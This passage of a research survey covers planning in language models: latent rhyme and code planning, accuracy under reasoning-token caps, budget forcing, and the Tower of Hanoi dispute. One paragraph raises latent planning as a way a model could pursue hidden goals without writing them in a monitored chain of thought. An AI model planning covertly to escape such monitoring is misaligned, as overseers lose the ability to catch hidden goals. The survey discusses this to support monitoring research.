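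The patching experiment used only five pairs of opening lines. It measured the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the words leading up to the rhyme prepared for it. It also doesn't explain why Gemma 3 27B differs from the larger Llama model, which can't be due to size alone.

The four couplet studies changed different things and tested backward planning in different ways:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Test of backward planning | Result of that test |
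|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a planned word | Compare the new line with the old | The line changed to fit the new word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for a rhyme sound | Finish the old and new lines under steering | Little difference |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between rhyme families | Refill the last word without the first line | Above chance in every model |
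| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Hidden states copied from another couplet | None | Not applicable |

### Planning in code

Code offers a different test of planning, because an early choice can commit a program to a particular method. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a token that appears later, and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token leading up to the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

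In one exercise, the model has to build the largest possible number from a list of digits. It begins its code with `digits` and then calls `sort`. A feature promoting `sort` is already active just before the model writes `digits`, and suppressing it makes the model start a different program that fails the tests. In another exercise, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" influences the model's choice of a comma eight tokens before the "1". Suppressing the feature makes the model close the bracket instead, without ever specifying which element to sort by.

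A third example is less convincing. The model computes a tetrahedral number with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the 2 in that formula back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. At that point the model has not yet processed which number to find, so the hidden state can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature made the model switch to a wrong method, but the suppression may have disturbed something more general. A feature can evidently meet all of the researchers' criteria without holding a specific plan.

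Of 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve, 13 were classified as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing a feature produced nonsense. The model could also switch between planning and improvising within a single program.

The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral number exercise, it had features for the correct formula and for a wrong one containing a minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the model better at choosing between plans that the base model can already form. However, the comparison favours the tuned model because they included only exercises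 that the tuned model had solved.

They also gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet. It finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. By their criteria, the model improvised a rhyme that Haiku had planned. But those criteria require a feature for the exact later word. The circuit also contained features for the word's sound, which Maar and colleagues' looser definition might have counted as planning.

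### How far the evidence reaches

These models usually plan a single word, a rhyme or a short phrase. The best example of a plan that shapes a whole line comes from Haiku, and that line is only seven words long. The other causal experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly far fewer, and had them write couplets, short answers or a few lines of code. None of them tested whether a model can hold the outline of an argument or a large program in its hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen note that the lack of transcoders for large open models makes such tests difficult. The most capable models may therefore plan further ahead than anyone has measured.

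Several of these researchers care about latent planning because it could escape monitoring. By reading chains of thought, developers have caught models pursuing hidden goals, but Hanna and Ameisen warn that this check could fail if a model can plan without writing anything down. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size, so they recommend watching for it in larger models.

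## Accuracy when reasoning is cut to a set number of tokens

Models tend to write out plans longer than a phrase in their reasoning, and researchers can find out how much a model relies on that reasoning by limiting it. In a cap sweep, they give the same model the same questions several times, change only the cap on its tokens, and compare the scores. This shows fairly clearly how much accuracy falls under a tighter cap, but it is harder to tell why.

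### Unfinished answers and wrong answers

Under a cap, a model can fail a question by running out of tokens or by giving a wrong answer, and the score usually treats both the same way. Take two models that each attempt 100 questions under the same cap:

| Invented figures | Finished, right | Finished, wrong | Unfinished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 2 | 58 | 40% |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% |

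A higher cap could help model A a lot, but it could add at most ten correct answers for model B, because B finished before reaching the cap on the other 90 questions.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, separate the two failures with a formula. Let $F(b)$ be the share of responses that finish within $b$ tokens, $\alpha_c$ the accuracy of those responses and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy of the rest. Then

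$$\text{accuracy}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c(b) + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t(b)$$

Qwen3-8B was tested on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. It finished 37.4% of its responses within the limit, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished responses, 31.8% were also marked right, because the scoring software searched the text for an answer and, if it found none, took the last number. Overall accuracy was therefore $0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 56.9\%$.

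With reasoning switched off, the same model got 93.1% under the same cap and used only 152 tokens on average. If the two accuracies stayed the same, about 91% of the reasoning responses would have to finish to match that 93.1%. In the experiment, reasoning caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens.

The 99.0% probably overstates the score the model would reach if every response finished, because responses that finish early tend to come from easy questions. In *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, tokens per question, averaged across models, grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. A cap therefore cuts off responses to the hardest questions first, and those are the questions a model is most likely to get wrong even without a cap.

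Nie and colleagues also report that bigger models lose more accuracy. At 512 tokens, switching reasoning on lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by about 77 points for models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that size is responsible, because the smallest model belongs to the Qwen3 generation and the other two to Qwen3.5, and the loss hardly changed between 9 and 27 billion parameters. The larger losses may instead arise because Qwen3.5 models write longer reasoning.

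### Asking, cutting off and forcing an answer

The simplest way to limit a model's reasoning is to ask for less. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens on programming tasks. The share of responses that went over the limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, barely changed for most of the other models, and rose for OpenReason-7B.

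General requests for brevity were no more dependable. One prompt told the models to consider inputs, outputs and edge cases briefly and to skip step-by-step reasoning. It cut the share of tasks on which Qwen3-8B used up its output allowance from 21.4% to 3.6%, with similar accuracy. Qwen3-32B, which already rarely ran out of tokens, lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy under this prompt and another that asked for concise reasoning, but largely kept its accuracy under the explicit limit of 8,000 tokens.

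A hard cutoff always keeps the model within its token limit, but the model may not have written an answer by then. Budget forcing also enforces the limit, but it gets an answer because software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model then moves on to answering. Twist and colleagues credit the method to *s1*, a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and others. The term also covers making a model continue reasoning when it would have stopped.

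Whether a model is cut off or made to answer at the limit can matter more than the number of tokens it gets. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, and it scored 54.8%. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited only the reasoning of Qwen3-14B, to 2,000 tokens, then let it answer, and it scored 89.6% on the same benchmark. Model size can't explain much of the gap, since Yang and colleagues measured 94.6% for Qwen3-8B and 94.4% for Qwen3-14B without a limit.

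However, a model can still reason in its answer after its reasoning is cut off. Qwen3-14B used 2,673 tokens on average under the 2,000-token limit, because the limit didn't count the answer. It also scored 86.3% with its reasoning switched off, so it can work out most of these problems in the answer itself. Allowing 2,000 reasoning tokens raised its score by only about three points.

Nie and colleagues measured the effect of giving the answer its own token allowance by comparing two versions of one method. Both versions first try each question without reasoning, and use reasoning only if that attempt runs out of tokens. In one version, the reasoning and the answer share a cap, while in the other, the answer is generated in a separate pass from the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was finished. The separate pass raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 12.2 points at 2,048 tokens, where 91% of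 the reasoning attempts hit the cap, and by 2.2 points at 4,096 tokens, where 55% did.

### Reasoning that never reaches the code

Models can use up even a generous token limit before they answer. Twist and colleagues gave their models 32,000 tokens on six sets of programming tasks, and they use "overflow" to describe a model spending all of its tokens on reasoning and writing no code. Overflow was mostly rare on short, self-contained functions, but on the harder sets several models overflowed on more than half of the tasks. Some models often overflowed even when the answer took very few tokens to write, as when they had to find an input that would make a short function return a given output.

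The model was looping in 94% of the overflows. The researchers counted a loop only if the end of the reasoning repeated itself at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. Long reasoning alone was not a sign of looping, since 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer contained no loop.

These figures don't prove that loops caused the failures. A model may start repeating itself because it can't find a workable next step, in which case it would have failed anyway. The models always chose the most probable next token, which can encourage repetition, so other settings might produce fewer loops.

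Budget forcing ends a model's reasoning at a set number of tokens and makes it answer, which helps to show whether a model stuck in a loop could have solved the problem. Twist and colleagues ended the reasoning at every multiple of 4,000 tokens from 0 to 28,000 and left the rest of the 32,000 for the answer. For CodeReason-7B, a moderate limit raised average accuracy by almost 20 points over unrestricted reasoning. The model could therefore solve many of the problems on which it had run out of tokens, at least after a few thousand tokens of reasoning.

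Most models improved sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off, though several kept improving at larger limits on the hardest programming sets. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning. The researchers picked each model's best limit after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a limit in advance should expect a smaller gain.

Unrestricted reasoning also used many more tokens per correct answer. Llama-R1-8B generated about 300,000 without a limit and 61,000 with its best limit. But switching reasoning off altogether lowered the scores of the strongest model, Qwen3-32B, by 25 and 30 points on the two competitive programming sets.

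Shorter reasoning can also turn unfinished answers into wrong ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes an experiment that made a model with 1.5 billion parameters less likely to produce words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Its responses on MATH-500 became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. Failures from excessive reflection and truncation fell from 86% to 37%. These figures seem to be shares of all the model's errors. If so, the model gave wrong answers to many questions that it had previously left unfinished.

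### The same caps on six models

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 1,288 competition maths problems under a series of token caps. The table orders the models by average response length under the loosest cap shown.

| Model | Average tokens at 32K | Accuracy at 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 58.6% |
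| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,472 | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 42.8% |
| Hunyuan3 | 9,552 | 81.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 46.3% |
| Step-Flash | 10,147 | 80.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 53.4% |
| GLM-Air | 11,278 | 86.1% | 71.7% | 49.6% | 28.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15,207 | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 21.0% |

Models that naturally write less tend to lose less accuracy when their reasoning is capped. Between the loosest and the tightest cap, Gemini 3 Flash lost 33 points and Qwen 3.6 Plus lost 59. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Qwen 3.6 Plus had an accuracy of 0.1%.

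Step-Flash doesn't fit the pattern, because it lost only 27 points, the least of any model, although its responses were longer than average. Its average was high because it used about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME, the hardest set, but only about 4,100 on MATH-500. Under the 4K cap it used the fewest tokens of any model, 2,619 on average, so many of its responses must have finished well before the cap. The share of responses that fit under a cap matters more for accuracy than their average length.

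The cap also changes which model scores higher. Qwen3-Next beat Step-Flash by 8 points at 32K but trailed it by 11 at 4K. Tighter caps reduce accuracy most on hard questions. Between 16K and 4K, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 93% to 20% on AIME, but only from 99% to 82% on MATH-500. Qwen3-Next solved none of the AIME problems at 4K. It averaged 4,096 tokens per problem, exactly the cap, so every response must have hit the limit.

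Some comparisons "at the same budget" are less impressive than they sound, because the models use similar numbers of tokens on average but have different limits. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reason briefly and report that it outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 62.7% to 54.4%, at about 1,500 tokens per response. Their model could write up to 8,192 tokens when a problem needed it. Gemini's responses averaged 2,020 tokens on AIME, which suggests a cap of about 2,048, and that would have left it much less room for hard problems.

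### A rising curve and a falling one

Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-14B finish its reasoning on each MATH-500 problem, then kept only the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 60% of that reasoning and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy rose steadily with the share they kept, from 86.3% with no reasoning to 94.4% with all of it.

This procedure saves no tokens, because the model has to write the full reasoning first. It also allows more tokens for problems with longer reasoning, while a fixed cap is the same for every problem. With fixed limits of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 reasoning tokens, Yang and colleagues measured scores of 89.6%, 91.2%, 90.8% and 92.2%. The dip at 4,000 is a difference of two problems out of 500.

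*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) reports a very different curve for function calling, in which a model picks one of two to four available functions and fills in its arguments, for example to look up the weather in a given city. The model wrote its reasoning up to a set number of tokens, and then software prompted it for the function call. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 tasks, including the share on which it chose a wrong function from the list or made up one that wasn't on it.

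| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong function | Made-up function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 32.5% | 20.0% |

A few words of reasoning let the model identify the right function before calling it. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it often abandoned that choice. In one task about the weather, it picked a suitable function after 32 tokens but a nonexistent photosynthesis function after 256. The model always had another 256 tokens for the function call, and only 1.5% of its outputs contained no readable call, so unfinished answers can't explain the drop in accuracy. In a finer sweep of reasoning budgets, accuracy was highest at 8 to 16 tokens.

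The contrast comes partly from the tasks, since a competition problem needs a series of steps that build on one another, while choosing among four functions takes one decision and some copying. Of the tasks that the model solved at any budget, it solved 53% with no reasoning and 89% with 32 tokens or fewer. The models also differ in their training. Qwen3 was trained in long reasoning, and Qi notes that such models may do best with far more than 32 tokens.

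The two experiments also change different things. Yang and colleagues remove reasoning that the model chose to write, so their curve ends at the reasoning's natural length. In Qi's experiment, the Qwen2.5 models used every token of every budget. Qi concludes that they had no natural stopping point and that accuracy fell because their reasoning got worse, not because they were forced to keep writing.

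That conclusion is open to doubt because a model can finish its reasoning without producing the token that ends the text. In a related test of Qwen2.5-7B with 32 reasoning tokens, 46% of the responses already contained the start of the function call. With 256 tokens, a model that began its answer this early would have to generate most of the tokens after that point. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly ever began its call that early, so this explanation fits the larger model better. The larger model also had the steeper fall, from 82.5% at 32 tokens to 18.0% at 256.

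Results from Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, support the idea that stopping matters. It ended its reasoning early in 68% of cases at 256 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% at 32 tokens to 66.5% at 256, still far above the 29.5% it scored without reasoning. Extra tokens hurt all three models on this task, but accuracy fell below its level without reasoning only in the two that never stopped by themselves.

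### Dividing a small budget

A developer can also divide a token budget among several steps, such as planning, drafting and checking, instead of using it all on a single attempt. Each step needs its own prompt, which usually repeats the question and the evidence, so the prompts can use up a small budget before the model writes an answer.

In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) looked for the token budget at which extra steps such as planning and checking start to help. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports that each required at least two arithmetic operations. One system retrieved passages from the report and answered in a single call. The other first had the model plan what to search for, then retrieved passages, drafted an answer and ran a program that checked the citations, units and arithmetic. With larger budgets, it could also draft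 several answers and repair faulty ones.

The budget is in output-equivalent tokens. An input token costs a sixth as much as an output token for this model, so a 3,000-token prompt counts as about 500 tokens.

| Budget | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

The crossover falls between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens because, at 1,000, the planning call left too few tokens for a draft, and the system produced one for only about 1% of the questions. The software also blocked any call whose longest possible output might exceed the budget, even if the actual answer would have fitted. With shorter prompts or a less cautious rule, the crossover would occur at a smaller budget.

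The 3.4-point lead at 1,500 tokens probably comes from planning alone. At that budget, the system had room for only one draft and no repairs, so the checker could not replace a bad answer with a better one. Planning may have helped the system find the right passages. The lead stayed between 3 and 5 points at every larger budget, although these budgets allowed more drafts and repairs.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the single call at large budgets. Its answer was capped at 256 tokens, so larger budgets gave it more passages but no more room to reason. The results show that the structured system beats a brief answer at budgets of 1,500 tokens or more, but not that it beats a single call that uses the same budget for reasoning.

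Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, replace the fixed sequence of steps with an algorithm that decides as it goes. It works under a hard cap $B$ on all the tokens spent on one question, prompts included. Before every call to the model, it checks that

$$C + \text{tok}(p) + L \le B$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens already spent, $\text{tok}(p)$ the length of the next prompt and $L$ the longest output the call may produce. Total spending therefore can't exceed the cap.

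After each attempt at the question, the algorithm checks whether the most common answer has a large enough share of the attempts and a large enough lead over the runner-up. If so, it stops and returns that answer. If not, it counts how many new answers appeared in the last few attempts. If there were few or none, there are at least two candidate answers, and the budget allows a comparison, it stops generating and has the model compare solutions. Otherwise, it generates another attempt if the budget allows, and returns the most common answer if not.

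Suppose the first six attempts give 12, 15, 12, 15, 12 and 15. Neither answer has a majority, and a seventh attempt would probably produce one of them again. The algorithm then gives the model the problem and one solution for each answer, and prompts it to pick the solution more likely to be right. It repeats this up to three times and randomises the order of the solutions, since their position tends to affect which one a model picks.

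Chang and colleagues tested this with two Llama 3.1 models on four benchmarks and three caps, and it was the most accurate method in 22 of the 24 combinations. These are the averages over the four benchmarks for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53.8% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Many attempts, majority vote | 55.9% | 57.7% | 58.8% |
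| Knockout (comparisons on a fixed schedule) | 54.0% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| BOSS | 57.1% | 60.5% | 62.5% |

With 2,000 tokens, the fixed schedule of comparisons is less accurate than a simple vote and barely more accurate than a single attempt, but with 4,000 it overtakes the vote. BOSS avoids most of the loss at small budgets because it seldom makes comparisons there. It moved on to comparisons for 32% of questions at 2,000 tokens, 84% at 4,000 and 94% at 8,000.

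Comparing attempts helps because the right answer is often among them but in the minority. At 4,000 tokens, BOSS correctly answered 25% of the questions that voting got wrong even though some attempt was right, and it got wrong 2% of the questions that voting got right. Its advantage depends on having spare tokens. When the researchers matched methods by the tokens they actually used, about 2,500 per question, a method that only samples and votes scored 0.2 points higher than BOSS.

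A single direct attempt is best when the token budget is too small to fit the whole sequence of steps. Once the sequence fits, a step is worth including if it adds something the attempt lacked, such as better evidence or a rival answer. Both studies limit the single attempt to a short response, 256 tokens in one and 1,024 in the other. Neither tests a reasoning model that plans and checks its work within one long chain of thought, which might gain less from steps imposed from outside.

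### Whether the model planned for the cap

If a model doesn't know about a cap and always picks the most probable token, its first 4,000 tokens are the same whether the cap is 4,000 or 32,000. Testing the model at several such caps therefore measures how far one chain of reasoning has got at each point. It can't show how the model would have reasoned if it had known it had only 4,000 tokens.

A limit stated in the prompt could lead the model to choose a shorter method, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it did. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to keep its output short, it scored 91.2% with an average of 3,131 tokens. When they instead let it reason as usual but cut it off at 3,000 reasoning tokens, it also scored 91.2%, with an average of 3,315 tokens. When asked to be brief, the model may have planned a shorter solution, or it may have done the same work and left out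 some checking.

Qi's experiment similarly compared reasoning that was cut off with a plan designed to fit the limit. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 64.0% accuracy when its free reasoning was stopped after 32 tokens. It reached the same accuracy with a template of at most 30 tokens that made it name the function first and then the key arguments. The model made up a function in 2.5% of cases with free reasoning and in none with the template.

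To tell whether a model planned for a token cap or was merely cut off by it, researchers would have to look at its reasoning as well as its score. They could impose the same hard cap in two runs, mention it in the prompt for only one, and compare how the reasoning begins. A model that plans for the cap should choose a different approach early in the run where the prompt mentions it.

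## Puzzles and long tasks that outgrow the budget

Most experiments that vary the token cap use tasks with short answers, so the cap mainly cuts into the reasoning before the answer. When a task needs an answer of hundreds or thousands of steps, a model can know what to do and still run out of tokens before it finishes writing the steps down. It can also make an early mistake and fail with most of its budget unused. In 2025, researchers disagreed about which of these had happened when reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

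### The Tower of Hanoi in tokens

The puzzle has three pegs and $N$ discs of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. Before the largest disc can move, the other $N-1$ have to be on the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move again to get on top of it. The shortest solution for $N$ discs therefore contains the solution for $N-1$ discs twice, plus one move:

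$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, used OpenAI's tokenizer to estimate that a model needs about 10 tokens to write one move. At that rate, a full list of moves takes the following number of tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
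| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | No |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the full list of moves for 13 discs, even if it understands the puzzle. If it writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer, it runs out of tokens at 12. Raising the limit helps little because each extra disc doubles the length of the list. GPT-6 Astra's output cap of 128,000 tokens has room for 13 discs, and Gemini 4 Argon's million tokens have room for 16.

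### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of counters swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. All four puzzles can be made larger without changing the rules.

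The Apple researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. The models could not run code.

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly well below the token limit. This drop in reasoning length was largest in o3-mini. Giving the models the solution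 algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the results. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, took them as proof that even reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond what they were trained on. Simon Willison, on his blog, described puzzles that researchers can enlarge until a model runs out of output tokens.

Lawsen's comment, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote, made three objections. The first was about the token limit. The second was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The third came from an experiment in which Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models were nearly always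 right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

An early draft of the comment also assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a budget of 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven discs, almost exactly where the models failed. Commenters pointed out that models don't write this way. The revised comment concedes that most models failed before nine discs, well below the limit. It suggests that they cut their answers short by choice, and cites an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

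In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. With eight discs, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. Most models failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Random sampling wasn't the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles with sampling, but collapsed at that size when it always chose its most probable token.

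The token limit therefore explains the failures at 13 discs and above, and perhaps some at 12. It can't explain the failures at eight discs, where the full list of moves takes about 4% of the allowance. A tendency to avoid long answers can't explain them either, because it would shorten the list, not produce illegal moves. Lawsen's suggestion fits the drop in reasoning length better, since a model that predicts a very long answer might stop working through it.

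*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, had to solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is smaller. After another 40 invalid moves, its answer ended at move 63 with the claim that all the discs had arrived. A six-disc puzzle takes at least 63 moves, so the model may have been following the pattern of a smaller puzzle.

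### How a small error rate looks like a collapse

A model can fail suddenly as the puzzle grows even if it is equally reliable at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple case in which a model gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one. It then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. The length it completes with probability $s$ is

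$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this gives about 69 steps at an accuracy of 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times longer, but it would hardly change the score on a test of short questions.

Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
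|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A language model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time seems to fail suddenly between five and eight discs, but only because each added disc doubles the number of chances for error. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for only the first part of a ten-disc solution and varying how many moves they had to write. It numbered the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors add up.

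A constant error rate doesn't explain everything in the Apple results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get past move 100 with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. In River Crossing, the model's first mistake came as early as move 4, far too soon for small errors to have built up. A short rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution mostly tests whether the model can keep applying it, while River Crossing requires a search for moves that don't lead to a dead end. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had also seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

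### Carrying out a plan that the prompt supplies

To separate execution from planning, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. The words it receives serve as the plan, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge it needs.

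They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant error rate, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Since the model started close to 100%, it must have become less reliable as it went on.

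Accuracy may decline because the context gets longer or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was still lower than at the start when the history had no errors, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. It fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from next-token training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

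Larger models did better with length but not with errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers also read published records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on one benchmark and 48% on another, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes in such tasks is subjective.

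Reasoning before each answer kept earlier errors from lowering the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Earlier errors still lowered the accuracy of ordinary models, even when the researchers prompted them to write out their steps. Reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to favor a correct result over a consistent text. Their earlier reasoning was also absent from the context, so they worked on each turn afresh.

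Other remedies were less general. Showing an ordinary model only the most recent turns helped, but only because the last total contains everything the task needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 for a while, but it also made the model run out of context sooner.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model can add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With reasoning, the differences between models were large:

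| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula above to their results, so it assumes that the models never corrected themselves. Addition is also a relatively easy test, because a network can in principle add many numbers at once. The researchers then replaced addition with multiplication of two-by-two matrices, which is believed to require sequential steps. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a great deal.

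### Programs and single steps

A model that makes one error in a thousand steps is very unlikely to list a 12-disc Tower of Hanoi solution correctly, but it can write a program that generates the moves. The 15-disc programs in Lawsen's test show that the models could produce the procedure. They are weaker evidence of planning, because the solution is a standard exercise that, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, probably appears in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues excluded code because they wanted to test whether models can follow the steps themselves.

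*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested whether two reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, could carry out a correct plan in text instead of running it as code. After the models had solved a step by running code, the experimenters left the working program and its output in the context but told the models that they could no longer run anything. Accuracy was then at most 0.4%, even when the models could revise their answers. When they could run code on much deeper problems, the larger model often needed only a single run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and fixing the code.

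Another way to stay within the budget is to divide the work into many short calls. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, using a separate call for each move. Each call needs only a small window because the current position contains everything required to choose the next move. This is a practical case of Li and Wang's theorem that a window has to hold only the memory a computation needs.

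For an even chance of finishing 20 discs, a model could make no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. The system gets there by discarding answers that show signs of trouble and by voting. It samples answers for each move until one leads every other by $k$ votes. If a call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

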